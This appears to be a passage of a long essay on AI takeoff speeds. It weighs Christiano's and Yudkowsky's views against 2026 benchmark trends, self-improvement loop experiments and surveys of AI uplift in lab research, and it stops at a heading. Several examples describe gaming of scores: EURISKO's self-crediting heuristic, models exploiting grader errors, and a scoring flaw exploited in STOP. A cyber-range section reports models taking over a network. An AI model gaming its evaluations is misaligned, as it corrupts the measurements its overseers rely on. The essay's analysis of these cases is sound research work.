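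Equal multiples on METR's scale aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed this easier range roughly between GPT-4, in early 2023, and OpenAI's o1, at the end of 2024. Some of the speed-up that people date to 2024 may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

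On November 20, METR published new results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

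The gap looks wider still inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI. Extending METR's trend gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models. Critics replied that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the others.

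Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are well specified and its human times are for someone new to the project. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. If that continues, METR's chart could show steady exponential growth while usable work grows much more slowly.

Time horizons up to 16 hours grew along a fast exponential that became steeper, with no clear jump. Christiano would have predicted this kind of trend, though probably not such a steep one, and Yudkowsky would not have objected to it. Above 16 hours, a jump of several doublings could have happened in 2026 without showing up in METR's older tasks.

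### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Mythos Preview

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining 37 benchmarks of varying difficulty, so it keeps rising after models master the easier ones. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration coincides with the spread of "reasoning" models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

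The doubling of the slope also coincides with the speed-up in time horizons, but the two are not independent evidence. Coding and mathematics weigh heavily in such capability tests and also suit reinforcement learning unusually well, so one change in training could have steepened both trends. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had given a probability for such a doubling, which is a milder event than either was arguing about.

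Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, was a sharper test. Todd reported that it made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, while outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. He guessed that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. One of his readers corrected him, pointing out that the outsiders had used Anthropic's data and converted it to Epoch AI's scale so that they could compare Mythos with other companies' models.

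The correction makes the result much less puzzling. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so a model that caught up with the leaders would look like a jump in Anthropic's own series but ordinary progress for the industry. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up, and an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

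Todd also considered whether AI had begun to learn general planning and error-correction skills. If so, a model that can handle tasks of several weeks might need little further training to manage tasks of several months, and time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The same reader doubted this, because getting good at tasks that last weeks doesn't enable a junior programmer to plan a project that lasts years.

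Later scores suggest that Mythos didn't start a faster trend for the industry. The outside estimate for Mythos was about 161, which is probably slightly too high, and the leading public model in October scored 166. A rise of five points in six months is a little below the rate since 2024, which would fit a large training run that brought some progress forward. But the pace at Anthropic does seem to have increased, and METR found that it had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate.

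Even on the measure most favorable to Mythos, it was only about four months ahead of schedule. Christiano could expect a deviation of that size every few years, and Yudkowsky wouldn't consider it a threshold, so it is only weak evidence for either view over the other.

### Tests that went from failure to success in 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026 in "ARC-AGI-3", which reported that people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

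Part of this rise comes from the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", so the choice of setup changes which model is ahead. The fair comparison with March is therefore from under 1% to 79%, still a large gain in eight months. Scores on the test's predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose more slowly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra eighteen months later.

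The percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly, but this is weak evidence that the models changed abruptly. The test's designers chose problems that people found easy and models at the time failed, so scores had to start near zero. Any steady improvement in the underlying skill would then make the score rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. People with the slow-takeoff view would have expected the score to rise within a few years, though eight months is probably faster than most of them would have guessed. People with the fast-takeoff view could have accepted almost any date.

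The UK AI Security Institute's *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that testers try to break into, measure abilities closer to the ones that worry people. In December 2026, the institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" that both models took over the network in every run they completed, with no human help. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

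Going from no successes to success in every completed run is a jump between generations on a measure that matters in practice. But breaking into a network requires every step in a long chain to succeed, as in the 100-step example, so a moderate gain in reliability could account for the jump. The conditions also helped the models. They faced no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended.

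Christiano can point out that a weaker result came eight months earlier, in April, when Mythos Preview beat the institute's small, poorly defended network. Yudkowsky can answer that eight months is very little time to prepare, and that nobody could have predicted the month from a smooth index. The case fits Yudkowsky's description of how abilities arrive a little better than Christiano's, but it supports a fast takeoff only if other dangerous abilities arrive with even less warning.

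### Solved problems in mathematics

The clearest jump of 2026 was in mathematics. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", posted on LessWrong in December, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. The old rate was less than one a year, so by AI Impacts' definition this is a discontinuity of over 30 years, well above the ten-year minimum in its survey. However, the jump came from several models over six months, not from a single release.

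This measure also gives no partial credit. A famous problem is open because the best mathematicians have failed to solve it, so an AI slightly worse than them solves none. AI improved at mathematics for years, from school arithmetic to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, without raising this count. Once it surpassed the best people on some problems, many open problems became solvable at the same time.

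A longer list that includes easier problems would show more of the progress leading up to a jump. Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). If OpenAI gave the same list to its earlier models, the share would probably rise from each model to the next, and the remaining problems would give some idea of what to expect from the next generation.

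This case supports Yudkowsky's view more than the others do. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that he was probably the more optimistic of the two about theorem proving, which he expected to produce amazing feats with no commercial value. Christiano planned to forecast progress by drawing fairly straight lines through existing scores. But Christiano also said that AI might win an Olympiad gold medal well before it had a massive economic impact, so a burst of mathematical results in an ordinary economy isn't very surprising on his view either.

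Takeoff speed depends largely on whether AI research resembles work on the list of famous problems. If AI contributed almost nothing to research until it surpassed the best researchers, progress could speed up as suddenly as mathematics did in 2026. But much of AI research is ordinary work, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and a model can help with that long before it has better ideas than the people leading the research.

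## Experiments with small self-improvement loops that level off

Researchers have built programs that do some of the research work of improving themselves. An AI rewrites its own code, instructions or training data, a test determines which changes to keep, and the changed system makes the next round. If runaway self-improvement is possible, these experiments might show early signs of it. In most published cases the gains have tapered off, sometimes after two or three rounds. Proponents of both fast and slow takeoff say they expected this.

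### EURISKO

The first argument about a stalled loop concerns EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Its predecessor, AM, had rediscovered some elementary number theory using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, but it stopped making discoveries as it moved away from the topics those rules suited. Lenat gave EURISKO heuristics that could also modify heuristics. In 1981 he won a national tournament of the science fiction game Traveller with a fleet designed using EURISKO, and he won again the next year under changed rules. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and the program with 40%, because he had sorted through its results between runs.

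EURISKO's progress then stalled, partly because of how it rated heuristics. One new heuristic earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat decided that the deeper problem was a lack of common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. Hanson found this diagnosis convincing. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that EURISKO's improvements to itself had not led to enough further improvements, which amounts to a gain factor *k* below 1.

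These explanations are compatible, since a lack of knowledge could be the reason *k* was low. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether raising *k* would take decades of accumulated knowledge or a better design. For decades, nobody could test this on EURISKO because Lenat's code was not available to others.

### Reading a curve

Suppose a loop raises a test score by 10 points in its first round, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. Each gain is half the previous one, so the gain ratio is 0.5. If the pattern continues, the total gain approaches 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points. The ratio would equal *k* if each gain came entirely from the one before, but *k* can seldom be read this directly from real curves.

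Whether improvement appears to level off depends largely on the scale used to measure it. If the score in this example started at 80%, the three rounds would raise it to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains in score shrink, but the failure rate halves each round, so the length of task the system can complete grows exponentially, roughly doubling each round as in the 100-step example.

Gains also fade without any feedback, because anyone who keeps working on the same problem tends to find the easy improvements first. This happens even when returns to research are high. At an *r* of 1.2, for example, a researcher who puts in the same effort every round multiplies software efficiency by 2.3 in the second round, 1.6 in the third and only 1.1 in the tenth. A curve produced by an unchanging researcher can't show what would happen if the better software did more of the research.

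The most informative experiments compare a run in which each improved system makes the next changes with a control run in which the original system makes all of them. The difference in results shows how much the feedback contributed.

### Models that grade their own training data

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a loop that changes a model's training data. Their model, based on Meta's Llama 2, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and used the resulting model to write and score answers for the next round.

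The first model, trained only on a small set of examples derived from human data, beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The next two models reached 15.38% and 20.44%. The second gain was 0.93 times the first (5.1 points compared with 5.4), which looks close to self-sustaining. This is weak evidence because there were only two gains, and the later round used 6,942 pairs of answers compared with 3,964 in the earlier one. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had, and they expected the effect to saturate.

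*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for longer and found that the scores levelled off. It also tested a variant in which the model grades its own grading and trains on that too. The scores below are again win rates, but they are adjusted for answer length, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| What the loop trains | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gains between rounds |
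|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.5, 4.5, 0.6 |
| Answers and grading | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% | 4.8, 2.8, 4.0 |

The loop with the trained grader had not leveled off by round 4, although it trained the grader only in the first two rounds. This is the clearest case in this group of a plateau that moved when researchers changed one suspected cause. But four rounds are too few to show that the gains would have continued.

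Some loops have eventually made the model worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the score of a Llama 3 model that graded its own answers rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9% in the third round. The researchers had used the same prompts in every round and suspected that new ones would have helped. The meta-rewarding experiment drew 5,000 prompts from a larger pool for each round, so a lack of new prompts may explain some of these early plateaus.

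### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

Another kind of loop leaves the model unchanged and modifies its *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions and tools and controls how its answers are used. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the best one. They then ran this improver on its own code.

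With GPT-4, the average result on a test problem rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 came up with known search strategies, such as keeping several promising solutions at once and developing each one. An improver produced by four rounds on one problem also did better than the original on five new problems. On a set of logic puzzles, for example, it scored 75% and the original scored 21%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance declined over the rounds, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of 3% or more.

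*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a whole coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that edits its own code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent from an archive, has it study its own failures and write a modified version, and scores the result on a coding test. Keeping the archive lets the search return to versions that looked unpromising at first. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent had learned to view and edit files more precisely, try a problem several times and choose among its attempts. A run took about two weeks.

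Zhang and colleagues ran this control, with the original agent making all the changes. The score reached 39%, and the gains tapered off early. That was a gain of 19 points, compared with 30 when the agent improved itself. If feedback multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − *k*), then *k* is about 0.37. On Polyglot, a coding test in several languages, the gains were 14 and 24 points, which gives a *k* of about 0.42. This calculation is rough because percentage points aren't equal units of ability and both searches ended after 80 rounds. Still, the two estimates are fairly close, and both are above zero but well below 1, the level at which feedback would sustain itself.

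In that system, people had written the procedure that tells an agent what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too, then tested directly whether the system had become better at making improvements. The researchers froze improvers that had developed while working on paper reviewing and robot training, and gave them 50 rounds on an unrelated job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver produced a grader with a median score of 0, and the evolved ones produced graders scoring 0.63. Moving only the improver, without the agent it had been working on, gave almost the same result (0.62).

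This is the best evidence so far that a loop can improve the ability to improve. But some of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. The advantage of prior experience also mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep changing themselves, those with prior experience reached 0.64 and those starting fresh reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Experience led to earlier gains but didn't clearly raise the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

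### Agents that speed up training

The model itself stayed frozen in these experiments, but AI can also work on the code that trains models. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's own training run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

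At the recent pace of software progress, with efficiency doubling every six to eight months, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. The 23% gain shrank to 1% overall because the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, which is another case of a bottleneck. The loop is also only partly closed. A better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, but *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own search procedure.

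In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, runs a short training session, and keeps the edit if the model's predictions improve. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that together they cut the time to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That equals about five weeks of software progress at the same rate, though a hobbyist's script probably has more room for improvement than a leading company's code.

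Karpathy himself called the gains fragile, and adlrocha notes that some gains from one session didn't reappear in the next. Scoring hundreds of experiments on the same validation data will also turn up some changes that helped only by luck. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine AI agents worked on the same kind of script and kept 7 improvements from 75 experiments. One of the largest came from a familiar change, making the model nearly twice as big.

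Occasionally one improvement does make another possible. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an agent found a slow component in a training script, and later agents used the time saved to train on more data, which raised the score again. But in all these script experiments, the resulting model is far too weak to do research, so it never replaces the agent that improved it. The feedback that *k* measures is therefore absent, and the curve mostly shows how much the script could still be improved.

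Gains also shrank in a larger system, AutoSOTA, an agent that tries to improve the code behind published machine learning results. Using its logs, Ji and Ding (2026) found in *Rehearse* that 70% of the agent's changes helped in the first two rounds, compared with 43% from the sixth round on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. The expected gain per experiment therefore fell roughly twentyfold, from about 2.5% to 0.13%.

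The most recent test, *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave five leading models 24 hours and four graphics processors to turn a small model that hadn't been trained for chat into a useful agent in five kinds of work, including software repair and customer service. Each leading model could retrain the small model, rewrite its scaffold or do both. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing 83% of the gap to a human-built reference system.

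The first version that a model submitted for scoring typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. If the ratio of each gain to the one before it were constant, it would be about 0.25. In 25 of the 28 improving runs that the researchers reviewed and found free of cheating, the first step was the largest. One run by GPT-6 Astra went through 16 versions, and after some quick early gains, only two later versions set a new best.

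### Why the gains fade

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) states a theorem that if every round raises a score that can't exceed 1, the gains must approach zero, because they can't add up to more than the gap between the starting score and 1. This always applies eventually, but it can't explain most of the plateaus above, which came well below the maximum. The Olympiad graders, for instance, levelled off around 0.64, while a run that began with a good hand-built grader reached 0.70.

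A frozen model better explains many of these plateaus. The simplest test is to keep the evolved scaffold and replace the model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved agent, which had reached 50% with the model's predecessor. The same scaffold raised o3-mini's score only from 23% to 33%, so how much it helped depended heavily on the model. Evolved scaffolds don't always help other models this much. One evolved with o3-mini on Polyglot added only about one point to the scores of two Claude models.

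Xiao and colleagues made a similar swap. The small model averaged 16.9% with the scaffolds the AI researchers had written. The AI researchers' training raised this to 21.8%, while a version trained by the model's developer reached 33.9%, although its training hadn't included those scaffolds. Training could clearly have improved the model more than the AI researchers managed to. On the coding tasks, every model that GPT-6 Astra trained did worse than the untrained one, and it submitted the untrained one each time. None of the five AI researchers tried reinforcement learning.

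Changes to the model and changes to the scaffold also interfere with each other. In one run, training helped the small model solve five more tasks, but after the scaffold changed, the trained model solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one. Retraining for the new scaffold restored the advantage. If every change to one part undoes some earlier work on another, some effort in later rounds has to go to repairs, and the gain ratio falls even though good ideas remain.

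A loop can also stall for lack of a reliable way to identify good changes. Many self-training methods rely on the *generation–verification gap*, the extent to which a model is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. If a model produces a correct answer 30% of the time but can usually pick out the correct one from several attempts, training on its own selections will improve it. Once it produces correct answers about as reliably as it recognizes them, this training can no longer improve it. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) found that a version of the gap grows with the computation used to train the model, and that repeated self-training tends to use it up within a few rounds.

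This fits the self-rewarding results, where better grading postponed the plateau. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that when a grader stops improving, the model can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, for example by writing longer answers because they score higher. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, a flaw in one scoring formula let a program achieve an accuracy of over 1,000%. Games lack this problem because the rules determine who won, which helps explain how AlphaZero surpassed the best human players through self-play with a learning method that never changed.

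Ji and Ding tested how well language models judge proposed changes as a run progresses. They showed the models pairs of changes, one of which had worked and one of which hadn't, and asked which was better. When the models gave a consistent verdict, they were right 82.8% of the time at the start of a run. After three or more successful changes, they were right 56.9% of the time, little better than chance, although they gave verdicts just as readily. Showing them a short list of similar past attempts and their outcomes brought accuracy back to 83.5%. In live tests, a loop with this memory and a step for comparing ideas ended with better results on the same number of training runs.

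Poor judgment therefore causes part of the late decline, but probably not most of it. The expected gain per experiment fell twentyfold, while perfect selection could raise the share of helpful changes only from 43% to 100%, a little over a factor of two. To reverse the rest of the decline, a better judge would also have to find much larger improvements among the available ideas.

The length of a self-improvement loop tells us very little if the loop has no outside score. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own instructions and decided for themselves what counted as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped after one to three rounds because it saw no evidence of a problem to fix. GPT-4o almost never stopped and in one run continued for 101 rounds, adding ever more elaborate frameworks. These differences reflect the models' habits and don't measure how much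 improvement was possible.

A lack of computing power is the hardest cause to rule out, because few researchers can afford to keep running a loop long after it levels off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The *CoEvoBench* runs suggest that extra rounds alone don't help much. In runs with at least five versions, the share of versions that set a new best fell by more than half from the earlier part of the run to the later part. Experiments with more than four processors might still have found further improvements.

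None of these experiments isolates the remaining possibility, that research has low returns. A direct test would take a loop that has flattened and give it a stronger model, a reliable checker and much more computing power. If the gains still didn't resume, the ideas would have run out, at least for that task. Even that result would need cautious interpretation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that across 401 development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next, but it had fallen in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Human programmers level off on a given project too, and software has kept improving because they start new ones.

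### Three readings of the same plateaus

A sceptic expects that larger self-improvement loops would level off too. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is already changing research and engineering jobs but argues that self-improvement won't lead to a fast takeoff. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes what this could look like in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so as its weakest skills, including its ability to check its own work, become the bottleneck. He thinks there may be more of these cycles ahead than people expect.

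Someone with the fast-takeoff view can answer that self-improvement should level off below a threshold. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* acknowledges that most loops saturate quickly and suggests that today's models can't form and use a sufficiently complete description of the system they are improving. Without such a description, improvement stays partial or depends on outside help. This hypothesis would explain the plateaus, but there is no accepted way to measure how complete a description is, so we can't yet use it to predict which model will get past them first.

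Someone who shares Christiano's view would see loops that improve and then level off as the mediocre stage of self-improvement that he expected to come first, and would expect stronger models to improve more before leveling off.

Under all three readings, small loops were very likely to level off with the models of 2023 to 2026, so the plateaus barely change the relative odds of the three. But they are evidence against the view that a clever scaffold around an existing model would be enough for a takeoff.

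Researchers also disagree about whether better checking can fix the problem. Patel, who thinks results in AI research are easy to check, points to measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that can't be gamed. Patel replied that real advances tend to improve many measures at once, as when a design invented for translation also proved good at generating text and images. Checking many measures makes it easier to confirm a major advance after the fact, but it helps less with the hundreds of small changes that make up these loops. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks worked only partly on others.

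### Comparing models on the same loop

To distinguish between the readings, researchers could run the same loop with several generations of models, keeping the starting code, tasks and computing budget fixed. Each run would need a control in which the improver stays fixed. Without it, the gain ratio might only reflect easy ideas being used up first, rather than feedback. The total gain matters less, since everyone expects stronger models to achieve more. The table uses invented ratios to illustrate what each reading might predict.

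| Model generation | Lasting diminishing returns | Gradual rise | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

A steady rise in the ratio would be evidence against the sceptic's view within two or three generations, but it wouldn't refute every fast-takeoff view, because a ratio that climbs smoothly can still pass 1. The sceptic and someone who expects a late threshold would make nearly the same forecasts until the last row.

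Nobody has published this comparison in full, but some experiments come close. The Self-Taught Optimizer was harmful with GPT-3.5 but helpful with GPT-4, one generation later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a study by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process while running. This worked better than fixed procedures with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one. Both results show that self-improvement needs a capable model to work, as a believer in thresholds would expect, but neither shows a loop that sustains itself.

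*CoEvoBench* covers the widest range of current models. On the same tasks and budget, the models' average gains ranged from 6.8 points for Kimi K3 to 30.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the models' judgment. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-max, decided to retrain the small model before checking whether that was necessary. When the results were poor, it generated more data and tried again. GPT-6 Astra tested what it could achieve without training and dropped training after one bad result.

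Stronger models thus made a much bigger first jump, but there is little sign that they kept improving for longer. In all five kinds of work, one large step was followed by small ones, and even GPT-6 Astra had increasing difficulty improving a system it had already improved. This is only mild evidence against a ratio that rises quickly with ability, because Xiao and colleagues don't report the ratio separately for each model and ran no control with a fixed improver.

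These experiments also leave out the step that matters most for takeoff, in which the improved model does the next round of research. GPT-6 Astra spent its 24 hours improving a model with 9 billion parameters, which did none of the research in the next round. To include the missing step, researchers would have to use each round's discoveries to train a better GPT-6 Astra and have that model do the next round. Only a leading AI company could afford this, and each round would take months.

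## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Researchers at AI companies already use each model to help build the next, which is a slow version of the loop in which AI improves AI. Slow and fast takeoff views differ on when this should speed up research substantially. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up increasingly, starting well before full automation. If AI must instead pass a late threshold before it helps much, or if a few tasks that are hard to automate limit the pace of research, AI should make little difference until close to full automation.

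*Uplift* is the factor by which AI help speeds up people's work. It can refer to coding or to everything researchers do, and neither is the same as the speedup in overall progress. If AI makes coding instant, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding finishes projects twice as fast. If labour and computing matter equally to progress, and only labour has doubled, progress speeds up about 1.4-fold. The same company can therefore have an infinite coding uplift, a labour uplift of 2 and a 1.4-fold speedup in progress.

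### Randomized trials

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

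METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

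If developers withhold some tasks from a trial, the trial can miss AI's entire effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts two of them to 1 hour but doesn't help with the rest. The total falls from 100 hours to 82, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no speedup. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also had trouble measuring time, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

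The trials suggest that AI tools became more useful during 2025, but they can't show how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company, because its staff have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them on, and much of their work isn't coding.

### What technical staff report

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question, and 3 times the speed. On one question, respondents estimated 1.3 times the value for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

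Measuring speed overstates AI's value when AI leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who produces ten charts in an hour may have saved nine hours of drawing, but if only two charts were worth having, the research gained much less. METR also questions whether the reported gains in value are really that large, partly because its own staff reported smaller ones.

Anthropic's employees report higher figures. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x over about seven months, ending in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra cites informal reports from autumn 2026 of about 12x with internal models. These figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and the groups of people differ. wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card (a document that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x,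 pulled up by a few very high estimates.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold uplift across all work would mean. Anthropic would find having its AI just as useful as having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls this very unlikely for Mythos.

In the 2025 trial, developers who felt 20% faster were 19% slower, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the figure of 12 would fall to about 8. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people and much better tools. A constant bias couldn't produce the rise from 1.25 to 4, but estimates may become more inflated as a company's staff grow more excited about its models.

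Staff surveys can also give false reassurance. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation, which Christiano's view predicts.

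### More code, and research that Claude leads

Companies can measure code output without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, asked what an eightfold rise in code implies for research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. If the two kinds of work combine as in the simplest model economists use, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

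The table applies Kwa's formula to the eightfold rise in code. The estimated speedup of AI research hardly depends on σ, which measures how well coding can replace other research work. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough code and turn to other work, so only an enormous hourly speedup in coding could have produced eight times as much. A smaller hourly speedup is enough if coding is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of their time on it.

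| σ | Researcher uplift | Coding speedup per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

As Kwa recognized, the figures in the second column agree only because the rise happened to be 8-fold. For a hypothetical 32-fold rise, the same method would give anything from 3.6 to 9, so code counts will be less informative about research if they keep rising.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. AI also makes it easier to write code that hardly matters. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that after both corrections the real increase might be only about 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift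 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure research more directly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and whether Claude led a piece of work is a matter of judgment. The figure also leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from a few months of data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

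### METR's assessment of Anthropic

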